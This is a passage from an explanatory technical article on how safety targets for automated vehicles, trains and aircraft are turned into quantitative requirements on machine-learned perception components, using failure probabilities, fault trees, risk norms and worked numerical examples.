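# Assuring learned perception components against quantitative safety requirements

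## What is being asked of a learned perception component

Automated vehicles, trains and aircraft sense their surroundings with devices such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The perception component turns the sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as that there is a car 30 metres ahead in this lane. Developers usually build it with machine learning, by fitting a model, typically a neural network, to many examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Before such a system carries passengers or operates near the public, someone has to show that it will injure people no more often than a stated rate. That rate applies to the whole vehicle, but developers' evidence about the perception component is mostly its scores on labelled examples.

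*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a set of model safety arguments written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes two sample claims. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in images, correctly identifies the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain any. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compares the two claims and points out that nothing in the templates connects the detector's performance to the vehicle's crash rate. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the crash limit is one crash in about 450 hours of driving, while the detector fails on 13% of images containing traffic lights. These two figures are not enough to determine whether a vehicle with this detector meets the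 limit.

### The basic terms

A frame is one unit of sensor input together with the component's output for it, such as a single camera image and the boxes that the component drew around the cars in it. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report an object that is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an object that is not there. Components also get positions and speeds wrong. A vehicle that drives up to a stopped car receives dozens of frames with that car in them, which together make up one encounter.

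Whoever is responsible for the vehicle's safety must define its operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it may operate. In a worked example by Salay and colleagues, the domain is daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small city modelled on Karlsruhe. The domain determines which inputs can reach the component, but not how often each kind arrives, which is described by the operational profile. In the Karlsruhe example, crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) make up 3.5% of the profile. Salay and colleagues calculated this figure by counting such scenes in their test data, so it applies to real driving only if the people who collected the data encountered crowded scenes as often as the vehicle will.

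The work ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim like "the vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the writer breaks it into narrower claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one. The writer also records reasons to doubt a claim, such as testing that covered too little, and tries to answer them. In such a case, the crash limit is near the top and the 87% is at the bottom.

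### Specification by examples

An engineer programs a brake controller from a specification that states what the controller must do for each pedal position and speed, and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody has managed to write an equivalent specification for perception. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that rules can only partly specify how to recognise a pedestrian. People immediately recognise a child in a carnival costume or a man half hidden behind a van as a pedestrian, but no list of necessary and sufficient conditions covers all such cases.

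The intended function, g, assigns the correct output g(x) to every possible input x. Developers never write g down. They collect some inputs and ask people to label them, which gives the value of g for those inputs only. Training then produces a second function, the model f, which agrees with g on most of the labelled inputs. The labels do not establish whether f agrees with g on any other input, and nearly all possible inputs are unlabelled. For example, the number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, at 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. Most of those images are noise that no camera will ever produce, but the realistic ones still outnumber any set of labels.

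Salay and Czarnecki do not think the training set can count as the specification. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only its own members and may not be representative of other cases. Training also does not check the model against the examples, because the training procedure adjusts the model until it agrees with them.

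Lacking a specification matters in practice because the established methods depend on one. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, developers are supposed to specify a component's safety requirements completely and verify each stage of design against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply without a specification or a readable model, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods still apply. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and readable inner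 workings, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can apply to it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes from the literature that developers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, and that testing remains incomplete.

Developers can still write down some properties of a right answer. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that a box around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. This requirement is precise, but a tester can check it only after somebody has decided where the pedestrian is. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do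 and the requirements they can state.

So much depends on the labels, and labels can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels the same specialists had reached by adjudication. Sometimes competent people still disagree about an image, and no model can then agree with all of them. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) count the resulting error as a rate that training cannot remove.

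### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

A trained and frozen model always produces the same output for the same image. If it misses a cyclist in one image, it will miss her every time it processes that image. One could therefore argue that failure probabilities suit a bearing, which wears out at a random time, but not a program, which is either right or wrong on a given input. Civil aviation takes a similar view. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that current guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead demand a more rigorous development process where the consequences of failure are worse. Pai nevertheless expects numerical safety objectives to become mandatory for learned components.

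A program can have a probability of failure because nobody knows which input will arrive next. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) explains this with an urn of balls, each labeled with the number of an input. The more common an input, the more balls carry its number. A ball is white if the program answers its input correctly and black if it does not, and its color never changes. A person who draws blindly still has a definite chance of drawing black, equal to the share of black balls.

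Write p(x) for the probability that the next input is x, as the operational profile gives it. The failure probability is then

P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over every input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

Pai defines a learned model's failure probability this way, with an integral instead of a sum when inputs are continuous. Zhao and colleagues use the same sum and equate it with the probability of failure on demand, a long-standing measure in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems.

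Take an invented component that can receive only five inputs and has to report whether anything blocks the lane.

| Input | Probability | Correct answer | Component's answer | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, dry daylight | 0.700 | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Empty lane, dry daylight | 0.250 | Clear | Clear | 0 |
| Empty lane, shadow of a bridge | 0.030 | Clear | Blocked (false alarm) | 0.030 |
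| Car ahead, low sun behind it | 0.019 | Blocked | Clear (miss) | 0.019 |
| Overturned lorry across the lane | 0.001 | Blocked | Clear (miss) | 0.001 |

The failure probability is 0.030 + 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.050, or one frame in twenty. A test set with one example of each input would give a failure rate of 60%. The miss rate covers only frames that contain something to detect, so it is 0.020 / 0.720, or about 2.8%. All three figures are correct for the same component, so a percentage in a test report means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted and how they chose the frames.

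Suppose the vehicle instead drives a westbound evening route, where low sun makes up 0.119 of the frames and a car in dry daylight makes up 0.600. The failure probability triples to 0.150, although the model is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about software in general in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observing that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

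Nobody can fill in the table for a real component, because there are too many inputs to list, g exists only in the labellers' judgement, and p is itself an estimate. Testers therefore estimate the sum from a sample. Ladkin attaches two conditions to the urn. The person who records the colours, here the labeller, must see them correctly, and the program must start each run from the same state. A tracker, the software that links detections from one frame to the next, keeps state between frames, so the formula suits a single-frame detector better than the whole chain from sensor to track.

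The 95% in the vehicle claim is a confidence level. It describes how well the evidence supports a claim about a failure probability, while the failure probability itself describes what happens on the road. Zhao and colleagues strictly separate the two: an assessor may be unsure whether a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and further evidence can make the assessor more confident without changing the component. The 87% for YOLOv3 has no stated confidence level.

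### Three difficulties

The first problem is that detector errors are counted per frame, while the safety limit is set in crashes per hour. Salay and colleagues tested a lidar detector on 1,479 uncrowded frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, each with a car ahead of the vehicle. The detector missed that car in 5.2% of them. At the lidar's 10 frames a second, this comes to roughly 1,900 misses an hour on a road where there is always a car ahead. The limit is one crash in 450 hours, so there would be some 840,000 misses for every crash allowed. (The limit and the detector come from separate works, so this figure only indicates the scale.) A vehicle could meet the limit only if practically all of those misses were harmless. Many would be, because the car is far away or because the tracker bridges a gap of a few frames, but the harmless misses can't be identified from the 5.2%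 rate. Errors of the same kind also differ in consequence. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70.

Stating the vehicle's target in a different unit does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight for flight controls, because their failures are most likely to endanger the aircraft at take-off and landing, and a probability per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown system. Zhao and colleagues adopt the per-demand measure for perception and treat each camera image as a demand. This is convenient for testing, but a vehicle crashes during an encounter, which spans many closely similar images, and somebody still has to work out what a failure rate per image implies for the encounter.

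A perception component will also receive inputs that no example covers. A mechanical engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can be confident that it will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software permits no such inference, because a small change in input can change the output abruptly and failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Correct answers on two labelled frames therefore don't guarantee a correct answer on a frame that lies between them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to justify some confidence about untested inputs. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how reliably the model keeps to the right answer within each cell, and add up the results, weighted by the operational profile. They have demonstrated this on simplified case studies, but the input space for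 full camera images has far more cells than anyone could examine.

Harmful inputs tend to be the rarest. Suppose that in the five-input example only the overturned lorry leads to a crash, because the car in low sun is detected again a frame or two later. Developers who fix the bridge-shadow and low-sun failures cut the failure probability from 0.050 to 0.001, but the vehicle crashes as often as before. Salay and Czarnecki observe that even a representative training set can contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are rare in the world. In the example, more than a third of 1,000-frame samples drawn from the profile would contain no lorry.

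Ordinary software also has faults that are rarely triggered. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In principle, programmers can find such faults without triggering them, by reading the code and comparing it with the specification. A learned perception component has no full specification and its model is close to unreadable, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A great deal of evidence is needed, because safety targets for vehicles and aircraft are very low failure rates.

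The work of getting from the crash limit to a defensible claim about the component goes in this order:

1. Set the safety target for the vehicle and decide what share of it perception may use up.
2. Find the driving situations in which perception errors would cause a crash, and the sequences of errors that would do it.
3. Turn the result into a requirement on single frames, with an allowance for errors that repeat from one frame to the next.
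4. Specify what the training and test examples must cover.
5. Measure the failure rate on frames that match the operational profile.
6. Estimate the harm that is too rare to show up in tests, by simulation and from near misses.
7. Where harmful cases remain out of reach, add redundancy or monitors, or narrow the operational design domain.
8. Assemble the safety case, and revise it when the model, the vehicle or the roads change.

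## Setting the safety target and perception's share of it

A safety target consists of a harm, a unit of use and the highest tolerated rate, for example 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour of driving, or one injury in ten million hours. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) defines it more generally as an upper bound on the expected harm per unit of distance or time. The tolerated rate depends heavily on which harm is chosen. The crash limit in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues allows one crash in about 450 hours, more than 20,000 times the injury rate in the example, but it covers every crash, including those that injure nobody.

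### Limits set by severity

Older industries derive the tolerated failure rate from the severity of the outcome. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, judge the worst credible effect of each failure, and look up the rate tolerated for that severity. For civil aviation, Pai uses the US limit for small aeroplanes, under which a minor failure, one that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, give 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour as the target for a whole aircraft and 10⁻⁹ as the limit for each key component. These two figures are consistent if an aircraft has about a hundred such components.

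IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 for low-risk parts to 4 for high-risk ones. Goldman and Tsotsos list the highest failure rate that each level allows:

| Level | Failures per use (parts used infrequently) | Failures per hour (parts in continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has its own levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. To assign one, an analyst pairs each malfunction with a driving situation and rates the pair for the severity of the possible injury, the exposure to the situation, and the chance that the people involved can still prevent the accident (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, 2020). At ASIL D, the most demanding level, the standard limits random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same figure that Goldman and Tsotsos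 give for road vehicles. The standard sets no such limit for software.

A severity table lets the developer and the authority look up the same number before anyone builds the system. But the analyst has to assign each kind of failure a single severity in advance, and a pedestrian detector's misses range from harmless to fatal. If the analyst treats them all as fatal, the resulting limit is far stricter than the harm justifies.

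### Comparison with human drivers

Safety targets for automated road vehicles usually start from the harm that human drivers already cause. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) find no commonly accepted practice for certifying systems with learned components, and consider average human performance a promising basis for many of them. The targets in the studies they cite range from parity with human drivers to a hundred times fewer deaths per mile.

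A target based on human driving is easy to explain to the public, and accident statistics exist, but it is hard to decide which humans to compare with. Suppose a tenth of all driving, by people who are drunk, exhausted or reckless, causes half of all injuries. The other nine tenths then causes injuries at 56% of the average rate, so a target injury rate based on careful drivers is a little over half of one based on all drivers. The statistics also have to come from the kinds of road the automated vehicle will use, because a city shuttle and a motorway lorry replace very different driving.

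A related criterion, the positive risk balance, requires the automated vehicle to reduce total harm. The vehicle may cause new kinds of accident as long as the accidents it prevents outweigh them. If human drivers in a city kill ten people a year, three of them pedestrians, and automated vehicles doing the same driving would kill six, five of them pedestrians, the balance is positive by four lives and does not reflect the two additional pedestrian deaths.

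Dong and colleagues also list principles from other industries. Under French railway law, a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the population group where that rate is lowest. British law requires developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, weighing further reductions against their cost. For workers in large industrial plants in Britain, Goldman and Tsotsos give a highest tolerable risk of death of 10⁻³ a year and a target of 10⁻⁶. Within that factor of 1,000, the acceptable risk depends on the cost and effort of reducing it, so this principle alone will not give a perception team a number to design to.

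### What current road standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 covers harm from a vehicle function that has not broken down but is not good enough for the situation, as with most perception errors. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard lists several of these principles as possible reasons for accepting a risk, and each needs a benchmark. Developers who compare their system with existing traffic need accident statistics from the market where they will sell it. Those who claim a positive risk balance need an analysis of how much risk their system removes, and those who argue that further risk reduction is impracticable need a study of what more they could do. From the benchmark, developers derive an acceptance criterion for each harm that a hazardous behaviour could cause. Because they set this criterion themselves, an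 assessor has to examine the benchmark as closely as the test results.

The newest regulations take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), that it drives at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, notes that the drafters chose not to prescribe a single performance metric. In March, their co-chair said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed amendment to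 the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply it, and no method would count as better than another.

In the EU, fully automated vehicles need type approval under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Guidance on the regulation from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria. The regulation, as amended in March (European Commission, 2026), obliges manufacturers to meet some safety-management requirements through arrangements with their suppliers. If a supplier builds the perception component, those arrangements are a natural place to record the component's share of the safety target.

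German law sets two conflicting safety standards. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that several paragraphs in the German implementing regulation require operation free of hazards. No vehicle can achieve this, so read literally, these paragraphs would ban automated driving. The same regulation also requires test cases that can show an increase in safety over human-driven vehicles, and only this standard can be turned into a rate.

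### A separate limit for each class of injury

Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated vehicles, propose replacing the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. They object that an automated vehicle could meet a practically unlimited number of driving situations, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete. They also object to treating exposure, or how often a dangerous situation arises, as a fixed input, because it depends on the automated vehicle's design. If a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², a human driver who expects more may hit a pedestrian, and the analyst estimates how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated vehicle that detects the fault can slow down early. If its designers have also programmed it to avoid braking above 3 m/s² for comfort, it will seldom need to exceed 4 m/s².

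Their alternative, the quantitative risk norm, starts from outcomes. The developer first defines consequence classes, such as light injury, moderate injury and death, and sets a maximum rate for each. Classes for frightening near-collisions and damaged bodywork can be added. The developer then sorts all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h". Each type gets its own maximum rate, which becomes a safety goal for the design. The rates have to satisfy, for every class j,

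Σ f(j,k) < limit(j), summed over all incident types k,

where f(j,k) is the rate at which incidents of type k cause consequences of class j.

Suppose only two incident types matter: collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h, with a proposed maximum rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and collisions with pedestrians at 10 to 70 km/h, with a proposed maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Of the slow collisions, 70% cause light injuries and 30% moderate injuries, a split Warg and colleagues use as an illustration. The other figures are invented, with 50% of the faster collisions causing light injuries, 40% moderate injuries and 10% deaths.

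| Class | Limit per hour | From slow collisions | From faster collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ (met) |
| Moderate injury | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ (met) |
| Death | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ (exceeded) |

Preventing more slow collisions would not help. The developer has to reduce the rate of faster collisions to below 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or make them less deadly by having the vehicle drive more slowly near pedestrians. With a single limit on injuries of any kind, the developer would not have seen this.

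The norm has weaknesses. The shares of light, moderate and fatal injuries have to come from accident research, and any error in them carries over into the safety goals. A developer could also meet every limit while most of the deaths fell on one group. Warg and colleagues discuss a case where collisions with children are harder to avoid than collisions with adults, and say that safety goals assigning all the deaths to children would hardly be acceptable. They do not set the limits. They expect some people to dislike a document that states how many people a vehicle may kill per hour, but argue that current standards already tolerate deaths less visibly.

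### Dividing the target with a fault tree

Once the vehicle has a target, the developer has to divide it among everything that could cause the harm. The usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its causes branching out below. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event (an OR gate), their rates add, provided they are small. If several causes must occur together (an AND gate), their probabilities multiply, provided they are independent.

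Dong and colleagues set out a procedure for systems with learned components. A team of specialists uses guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to identify how the system's functions could deviate, why, and with what result. For each hazard, the team traces the events from cause to consequence, then places the causes at the bottom of the fault tree and the consequences at the top. The team assigns the tolerated rate to the top event and tries different ways of dividing it among the components until each can plausibly meet its share. If the detector falls short of its share, the developers retrain it or change another component. Only dangerous errors count toward the tolerated rate. For example, reading a red traffic light as green endangers people, while reading green as red mostly causes delay.

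An invented division of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour could look like this:

| Cause | Share per hour |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other missed or misplaced objects | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| False alarms that lead to hard braking | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Errors in predicting and planning | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failures of brakes, steering and computers | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reserve for causes nobody has listed | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

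Teams negotiate these shares. A calculation can check that their total stays within the target, but it cannot show that the shares are the right ones.

The structure of the tree is easier to get wrong than the sums. Pai reworks a published analysis of an aircraft system that warns pilots of no-entry signs. The earlier analysts equated a missing alert with a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is running, because the learned component has not recognised the sign. An analyst who looks only for broken equipment will leave this branch out.

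### From a rate per hour to a probability per encounter

A limit per hour can't be applied directly to a detector, because the detector can only miss a pedestrian when one is there. The conversion needs the exposure, which is the number of critical encounters per hour. An encounter is critical here if the vehicle would hit the pedestrian unless it reacted. Let T be the vehicle's target, s the share for missed pedestrians, λ the number of critical encounters per hour, and h the probability that a miss lasting the whole encounter leads to injury. The highest tolerable probability q of such a miss is then

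q = (s × T) / (λ × h).

If the safety target T is 10⁻⁷ per hour, missed pedestrians are allotted a tenth of it, there are two critical encounters an hour, and every miss causes an injury, then the allowed miss probability q is 10⁻⁸ / 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter. That is one miss in 200 million encounters. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does the same calculation with time intervals, dividing the mean time between pedestrians by the shortest mean time allowed between accidents. In this example, that is half an hour divided by 100 million hours.

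The result depends heavily on λ and h:

| Critical encounters | Misses that injure | Tolerable misses per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per hour | All | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 per hour | 1 in 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 per hour | All | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | All | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A miss doesn't always cause an injury, because the pedestrian may jump back or a separate emergency brake may stop the car. The fault tree represents this with an AND gate, which relaxes the detector's requirement in proportion. If one miss in ten injures somebody, the detector may miss ten times as often as it could if every miss did. This tempts developers to choose a small value for h, the fraction of misses that cause injury, and two mistakes in choosing it are common.

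One mistake is to count the same risk reduction twice. Suppose the vehicle passes 200 pedestrians an hour and one in 100 of them is in its path. An analyst can set λ = 200 and h = 0.01, or λ = 2 and h = 1, and gets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ either way. An analyst who takes λ = 2 from one report and h = 0.01 from another gets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too lenient.

The other is to use an average h when the detector's misses are not spread evenly across encounters. Suppose half of the critical encounters happen at low speed, where 2% of misses cause injury, and half at high speed, where 18% do. The average is 10%, which gives the 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the table. But if all the detector's misses happen on fast, dark roads, the correct h is 18% and the limit drops to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. So h has to be averaged over the encounters in which this detector fails, and developers seldom know which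 those are when they set the target.

Exposure also depends on how the vehicle drives, as Warg and colleagues stress. If it slows down near parked cars, pedestrians stepping out cause fewer critical encounters, and the same detector uses less of the risk budget. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues extend this by having the vehicle assess while driving whether it still meets its risk norm, given its current capability and the conditions outside.

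### Whether software should have a failure rate

The calculation above assigns a failure probability to software, whereas conventional aviation guidance requires only rigorous development, graded in development assurance levels. A fault tree that follows the industry's recommended practice therefore includes hardware failures but not software errors. The reasoning is that software errors are design mistakes, which developers correct when they find them, so there is no reason to allow for a tolerable number.

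Pai argues that this is not enough for a learned component. Its developers can follow a rigorous process exactly and still produce a model that gives wrong answers to some inputs. A reviewer could not have caught these errors, and they contribute to the hazard in the same way as a broken sensor. Pai therefore gives the component both an assurance level and a share of the numerical target, and includes insufficient model performance in the fault tree alongside the hardware failures.

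Pai answers several objections to this. One is that fault trees conventionally include only hardware failures as basic events. Pai replies that the mathematics works for any event with a probability, and that a learned component has a failure probability once the operational profile is fixed. Another is that the calculation treats the errors of a deterministic model as random. Pai replies that this assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that testers must verify the component on realistic, correlated images without assuming randomness. The strength of this answer depends on errors that repeat from image to image, which matter a great deal for the requirement on single frames. Pai accepts that the failure probability may also drift as the surroundings change, and wants the developer to describe the operational design domain carefully and consider how long the mix of inputs will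 stay stable.

Warg and colleagues reach a similar position for automotive safety. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software elements can inherit an ASIL A rating from one safety goal, and the goal still counts as ASIL A however many of them could violate it. Failure rates would show the accumulated risk, since a thousand elements that each fail 10⁻⁸ times an hour add up to 10⁻⁵ failures an hour. Warg and colleagues want one budget for design faults, random hardware failures and the limits of sensors, and they would keep the standard's process requirements as evidence that design faults are under control.

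A designer needs a target failure rate to decide whether a detector that misses 5% of frames is good enough. The best argument against setting one is that a rate is useful only if someone can measure it, and one failure in 100 million hours is one in more than 11,000 years of continuous driving by a single vehicle. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that test images can support even much weaker claims, because the people who assemble image collections hardly ever draw them at random from what the component will see. This is a serious objection to claiming that a component has met its rate, but not to setting one. Development rigour is still needed for the parts of the component that are ordinary software and for the handling of the training data.

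### Why the objectives for driverless trains diverge

Railway engineers have long used numerical safety targets, but they have not agreed on one for the perception component of a driverless train. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews the attempts. The goals are fairly settled: the system should recognise dangerous objects on the track, recognise people on it or close enough for a passing train to draw them in, and avoid unjustified emergency braking. EU rules allow developers to decide how reliably the system must meet these goals in three ways: following an accepted code of practice, comparing with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Only the last two are available for learned components, because no code of practice covers their safety-critical use.

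Explicit estimates have produced different results. Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues (2023) analysed selected driving functions one by one and set objectives that ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 2, with SIL 3 in exceptional cases. On the hourly scale of IEC 61508, SIL 1 to SIL 3 correspond to limits of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The German research project safe.trAIn extended this work and set a 1% probability of failure on demand, which is the SIL 2 limit on the per-demand scale.

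Comparison with driverless metros or human drivers does not settle the target either. Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so their safety record is weak evidence for open lines. Human drivers do work on open lines, but nobody has good figures for how well they see. A simple assumption is that a driver makes 10⁻³ errors an hour, which Thomas and Conrad think would be a comparatively high objective for a perception system. How demanding it is depends on what counts as an error. If every wrong frame counts, a system processing ten frames a second may get only one frame in 36 million wrong. If only missed obstacles count, and the train meets one every 1,000 hours, the system could miss every obstacle and still comply. Comparing the hourly figure with the 1% failure probability on demand also requires data on how often obstacles occur. The two are equally strict only if a train meets an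 obstacle every ten hours.

Accident data suggest a much lower benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis by Lahneche and colleagues (2024) in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to detect the obstacle and react in time. If so, a system could match human drivers while failing to prevent 70% of collisions. The 1% objective for the perception system is not directly comparable with this 70%, which also includes collisions in which the driver saw the obstacle but the train could not stop.

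Thomas and Conrad expect that better data on drivers and on obstacle frequency could lower the objectives substantially, if authorities and the public accept the argument. A German working group is preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human performance in the driving task, as a basis for specifying automated train operation.

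## Working down from crashes to misses in single frames

A developer who has set perception's share of the safety target still does not know how many frames the detector may get wrong. Most wrong frames do no harm, and harm usually comes from several together, when the detector loses an object for too long at a bad moment. The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which Salay and colleagues first published in 2021, is a template for finding those combinations and limiting how often they occur. It starts from a limit on crashes and works down to limits on errors in single frames.

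Two other arguments lie outside the template: the safety case for the whole vehicle, which contains the crash limit, and the case that the component's test data are sound. Within the template, every step follows from the rules of probability, so if the lower claims are true, the claim above them is true. Only the lowest claims depend on extrapolating from test results. An assessor can check the structure once, as mathematics, and then concentrate on the evidence.

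### Splitting the crash probability

The top claim is

P(crash) ≤ γ,

where P(crash) is the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash due to the component's errors. A state is a snapshot of the vehicle and its surroundings, one per frame, so at 10 frames a second there are 36,000 states in an hour. The claim assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. An analyst who expects the camera to fail now and then has to add its failure rate to the claims.

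This claim covers every crash that any perception error could cause, so no test can support it directly. The analyst therefore divides it by hazardous misperception pattern. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, suppose the vehicle is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. The dangerous sequences are those in which the component misses or misplaces the approaching car long enough that the vehicle pulls out in front of it. Each situation comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis and is defined without reference to perception.

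The limits for the patterns, plus a residual for crashes that fit no pattern, must stay within the top limit:

γ(res) + Σ γ(i) ≤ γ, summed over all patterns i.

Salay and colleagues require that no crash fits two patterns. If two situations can occur together, the analyst makes the overlap a separate pattern. Leaving the overlap in would only make the analysis more cautious, because it would count some crashes twice. The developer can then treat the top limit as a risk budget to divide among the patterns. If left turns prove harder than expected, the developer can give them a larger share and stopped cars a smaller one.

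### Three factors for each pattern

Let S be the situation and M the occurrence of a dangerous error sequence in it. Then

P(crash and M and S) = P(crash | M, S) × P(M | S) × P(S).

The first factor is the crash rate, which is how often the dangerous sequence ends in a crash. The second is the misperception rate, which is how often the sequence occurs in the situation, and the third is the exposure. They correspond to h, q and λ in the pedestrian calculation, except that q referred to a miss lasting the whole encounter, while M includes any sequence that is bad enough.

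An analyst can always set the crash rate to 1, which overstates the risk but needs no evidence. To justify a lower value, the analyst must use simulation to inject the errors into randomly chosen drives and count how many crash. The exposure should already be in the vehicle's hazard analysis. The exposure depends on the component only if the vehicle's planning accounts for the component's weaknesses, for instance by avoiding busy roads where the detector performs badly. Retraining the detector therefore mostly changes the misperception rate, and the rest of the argument remains valid. This saves a lot of work because developers often retrain perception components.

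For the product to be a valid limit, it must also be true that the component's errors never cause a crash in S without M. If the analyst has overlooked a dangerous sequence, the product leaves out the crashes that sequence causes, and the calculated risk is too low. Salay and colleagues suggest fault trees and similar analyses as evidence that the condition holds. The analyst can also simulate random drives through the situation and check whether every crash contained one of the listed sequences.

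### Conditions that affect perception only

A good detector rarely produces M, so few recorded drives contain it. But some conditions, such as rain, poor light or an unusual vehicle colour, make errors much more likely. Salay and colleagues call these perception-only conditions, because they constrain what the sensors receive and not how the vehicle drives. The misperception rate is the average over these conditions, weighted by how common each one is in the situation:

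P(M | S) = Σ P(M | S, C(j)) × P(C(j) | S), summed over all conditions j.

The weights can come from sources unrelated to the detector, such as weather records for rain or sales figures for vehicle colours, but they have to describe the situation being analysed. Poor visibility from rain is more common when roads are slippery, so an analyst studying braking on slippery roads can't use the yearly average for rain.

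The nominal condition covers everything that fits no other condition, including difficult conditions that nobody thought to list. Salay and colleagues want to separate these out in future versions. They point to CV-HAZOP, a systematic method for finding ways a scene can disturb computer vision, for drawing up the list.

### From error sequences to single frames

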